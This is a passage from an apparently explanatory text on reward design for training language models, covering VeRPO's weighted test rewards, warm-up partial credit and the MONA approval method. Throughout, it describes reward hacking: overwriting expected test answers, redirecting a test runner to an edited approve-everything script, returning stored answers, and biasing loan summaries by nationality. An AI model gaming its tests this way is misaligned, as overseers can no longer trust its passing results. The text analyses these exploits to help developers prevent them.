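Dropping criteria at random works less well when some of them are near-duplicates. If three criteria reward the same trick and each is dropped independently half the time, all three are absent only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which removes all three half the time, and this further improved the stronger judge's scores. The technique needs no extra calls to the judge, so it adds little computation.

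### Paying more for harder tests

For code, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRPO*, give more credit for tests that the current policy rarely passes. If ρ is the share of a group's programs that pass a test, the weight of the test is

w = e^(−2ρ) / (number of tests with a similar ρ)

where the denominator is a smooth count that stops many easy tests from outweighing a few hard ones. A program earns the sum of the weights of the tests it passes. A second, binary reward goes to attempts that pass everything, and the two advantages add up:

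advantage = advantage from full success + advantage from weighted tests

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems and let it revise each program up to three times after seeing the results. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on two benchmarks.

| Reward | Codeforces | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 31.6 | 30.5 |
| Pass rate | 33.4 | 29.6 |
| Pass rate and binary | 35.8 | 32.0 |
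| Weighted tests | 37.6 | 31.1 |
| Weighted tests and binary | 40.4 | 33.1 |

The model trained with the full method solved 8.8 percentage points more of the Codeforces problems than the one trained with the binary reward. Under the binary reward, 60% to 70% of groups had equal scores, compared with less than 25% under the full method. The model learned nothing from these groups. This result favours partial credit more than that of Li and colleagues, who found no benefit from giving harder tests more weight. They used a different formula and let the model submit only once. With a single submission, Wang and colleagues' gain was smaller, averaging 1.3 points across the benchmarks.

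The weights would help a tampering policy as well as an honest one. The agent whose program passes six of ten tests can overwrite the expected answers one file at a time. If every program in the group passes the same six tests, those tests have weights of about 0.02 each, and the four failing tests have weights of 0.25 each. Overwriting the expected answer for one failing test raises the pass rate from 0.6 to 0.7, but raises the weighted score from 12% of its maximum to about a third. As the policy learns to overwrite that answer, the weight shifts to the failing tests whose answers it hasn't yet overwritten.

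The binary reward doesn't counteract this, because an agent that overwrites all four files also earns it. The design corrects for tests that are too easy, not for tests that the agent can tamper with. Wang and colleagues did not measure exploitation.

### Partial credit first, a binary reward later

A designer can also use partial credit only until the policy begins to succeed and then switch to a binary reward, as Sun and colleagues did in DELTA. The switch takes away the reward for collecting easy points, but it doesn't undo what the policy has already learned.

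The small model with one logit per step shows how much a warm-up can help a policy learn an exploit. The table assumes that the policy starts with a probability of 0.05 for each of the four steps and that each step earns a quarter of the reward during the warm-up. The last column gives how much training on the binary reward is then needed for every step to reach a probability of 0.5.

| Length of warm-up | Probability of each step | Frequency of the whole exploit | Binary training still needed |
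|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 1 in 160,000 | 46,000 |
| 46 | 0.10 | 1 in 10,000 | 3,300 |
| 73 | 0.20 | 1 in 625 | 280 |
| 99 | 0.50 | 1 in 16 | 0 |

A warm-up of 73 units reduces the binary training needed to learn the exploit by a factor of more than 160. After this warm-up, the complete exploit is still rare enough to escape notice in a few hundred samples. The same arithmetic applies to an honest solution with four parts, which is why the warm-up is useful. A designer can't choose a warm-up length that prepares only the honest solution unless the honest solution's steps earn credit and the exploit's steps don't.

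The table also suggests looking for single tricks before switching, such as a skipped test or a file excluded from the coverage count. When the complete exploit appears once in 625 attempts, each of its tricks appears once in five. A developer who reads 50 attempts would therefore see each trick about ten times, but would probably not see the complete exploit.

### Approval in place of later reward

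The designs so far all let a successful exploit reinforce the steps that led to it. Farquhar and colleagues remove that connection. In ordinary reinforcement learning with separate rewards for each step, a step gets credit for its own reward and everything that comes later:

credit for step i = rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

Their method, MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement:

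credit for step i = immediate reward + approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a model or a written rule, but it has to judge the step without seeing how it turns out. The policy can still learn to prepare for later steps, as long as the overseer understands why the preparation is useful.

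Suppose an agent opens the script that compares its output with the expected answers, copies it, redirects the test runner to the copy, and edits the copy to approve everything. Under ordinary training, one success reinforces all four steps, whereas under MONA only the final step gets the reward for passing the tests. If the overseer sees no use in redirecting the test runner, that step earns nothing, however often the exploit succeeds. The redirection, and therefore the exploit, then stays about as rare as before training.

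This protection works only if the overseer objects to at least one necessary step, or prefers the honest alternative. Opening the script looks like ordinary debugging, and copying it first looks careful. If redirecting the test runner also seemed reasonable, each step would earn approval and the policy could learn them one by one.

The version of the test-writing model that Farquhar and colleagues trained with MONA kept writing varied tests. In the loan task, the model trained with MONA was about as accurate as it could be without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its accuracy.

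Exploitation returned when Farquhar and colleagues computed the approval from outcomes. They gave each loan summary to a frozen copy of the model, had it decide on the loan, and used the result as the approval for the summary. The policy learned to describe applicants of some nationalities more favourably than others, and the copy reacted to the tone. The policy could no longer coordinate with its own later decision, but it could still influence the copy's. Because the approval depended on what a summary led to, it restored the outcome-based reward that MONA was supposed to remove.

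This is a practical problem because outcomes are an easy source of feedback on single steps. Gao and colleagues trained their scoring model on outcomes, labelling a reasoning step as correct if at least one of eight continuations reached the right answer. The answer to a mathematics problem is hard to fake, but with a grader that an agent can trick, this method would label a set-up step as correct whenever one of the continuations tricked the grader.

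Farquhar and colleagues order ways of computing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is for the overseer to predict how they would finish the task themselves after the agent's step. Predicting how useful the step will be to the agent is less restrictive, and they expect this to suit most cases. An overseer could also use a prediction market, but its traders might notice that a summary hints at nationality and bet on a good result without mentioning the hint. The method that depends most on outcomes is to run the rest of the task and use the actual reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

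MONA gives up good plans that the overseer can't foresee along with the bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake and that MONA would probably not have taught it. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they consider monitoring for exploits the better first step. The overseer's approval doesn't have to be perfect, though. Even when they added a lot of noise to it in their grid world, they could still find a planning horizon at which the agent did its task without blocking the camera.

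MONA also does not prevent exploits that need only one step, such as returning stored answers to the tests. Designers therefore have to keep steps short enough for the overseer to judge. They also have to train on each step separately, because a single score for a whole attempt would reinforce all its steps together.

### A check before training

With any of these designs, a developer still needs to know which steps of an exploit earn points, and can find out before training. The developer first lists the steps of a possible exploit, carries them out by hand, and saves the state of the environment after each one. The developer then runs the grader on each saved state as if the attempt had ended there, and looks for the longest stretch of steps without an increase in the score.

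The number of steps in a run isn't enough to judge how hard the run is, because some steps are much more likely than others. A developer can estimate how likely each step is by starting the untrained policy from each saved state many times and counting how often it takes the next step. The table shows made-up results for the agent that can overwrite expected answers.

| Saved state | Binary reward | Pass rate | Chance of the next step |
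|---|---|---|---|
| Honest program passes six tests | 0 | 0.6 | 10% |
| Agent has found the answer files | 0 | 0.6 | 2% |
| One answer overwritten | 0 | 0.7 | 50% |
| Two answers overwritten | 0 | 0.8 | 50% |
| Three answers overwritten | 0 | 0.9 | 50% |
| Four answers overwritten | 1 | 1.0 | – |

The longest sequence of unrewarded steps is two under the pass rate and five under the binary reward. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in each sequence gives about 500 attempts before tampering is first rewarded under the pass rate, and 4,000 under the binary reward.

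Whether that difference matters depends on how many problems have this weakness. In a training run as large as Li and colleagues', the policy would easily find the exploit under either reward if every problem had the weakness. If only one problem had it, the policy would get about 220 attempts at that problem, and the chance of at least one rewarded act of tampering would be about 36% under the pass rate and 5% under the binary reward.

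The developer should also check whether the agent loses the points it earned honestly when a step fails. Under GRPO, the developer should count even a 0.01 increase in the score as rewarding the step.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a simpler version of this check for rubrics, which measures how the reward changes when the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases are edited. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing an answer changed the reward by about one point, so a developer could dismiss changes of that size as noise from the judge. When the same criteria were grouped without changing their wording, naming an item no longer raised the reward. These measurements agreed with what training later did to the medical answers. They tested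 only single edits, so a developer checking for a longer exploit would have to apply the edits in sequence.

The check covers only the exploits a developer thinks of, and a policy may find others. Its results can still show which repair is worth making. If the agent can overwrite the expected answers, moving them out of its reach ends that exploit under either reward, and the developer can keep using the pass rate to reward honest work.
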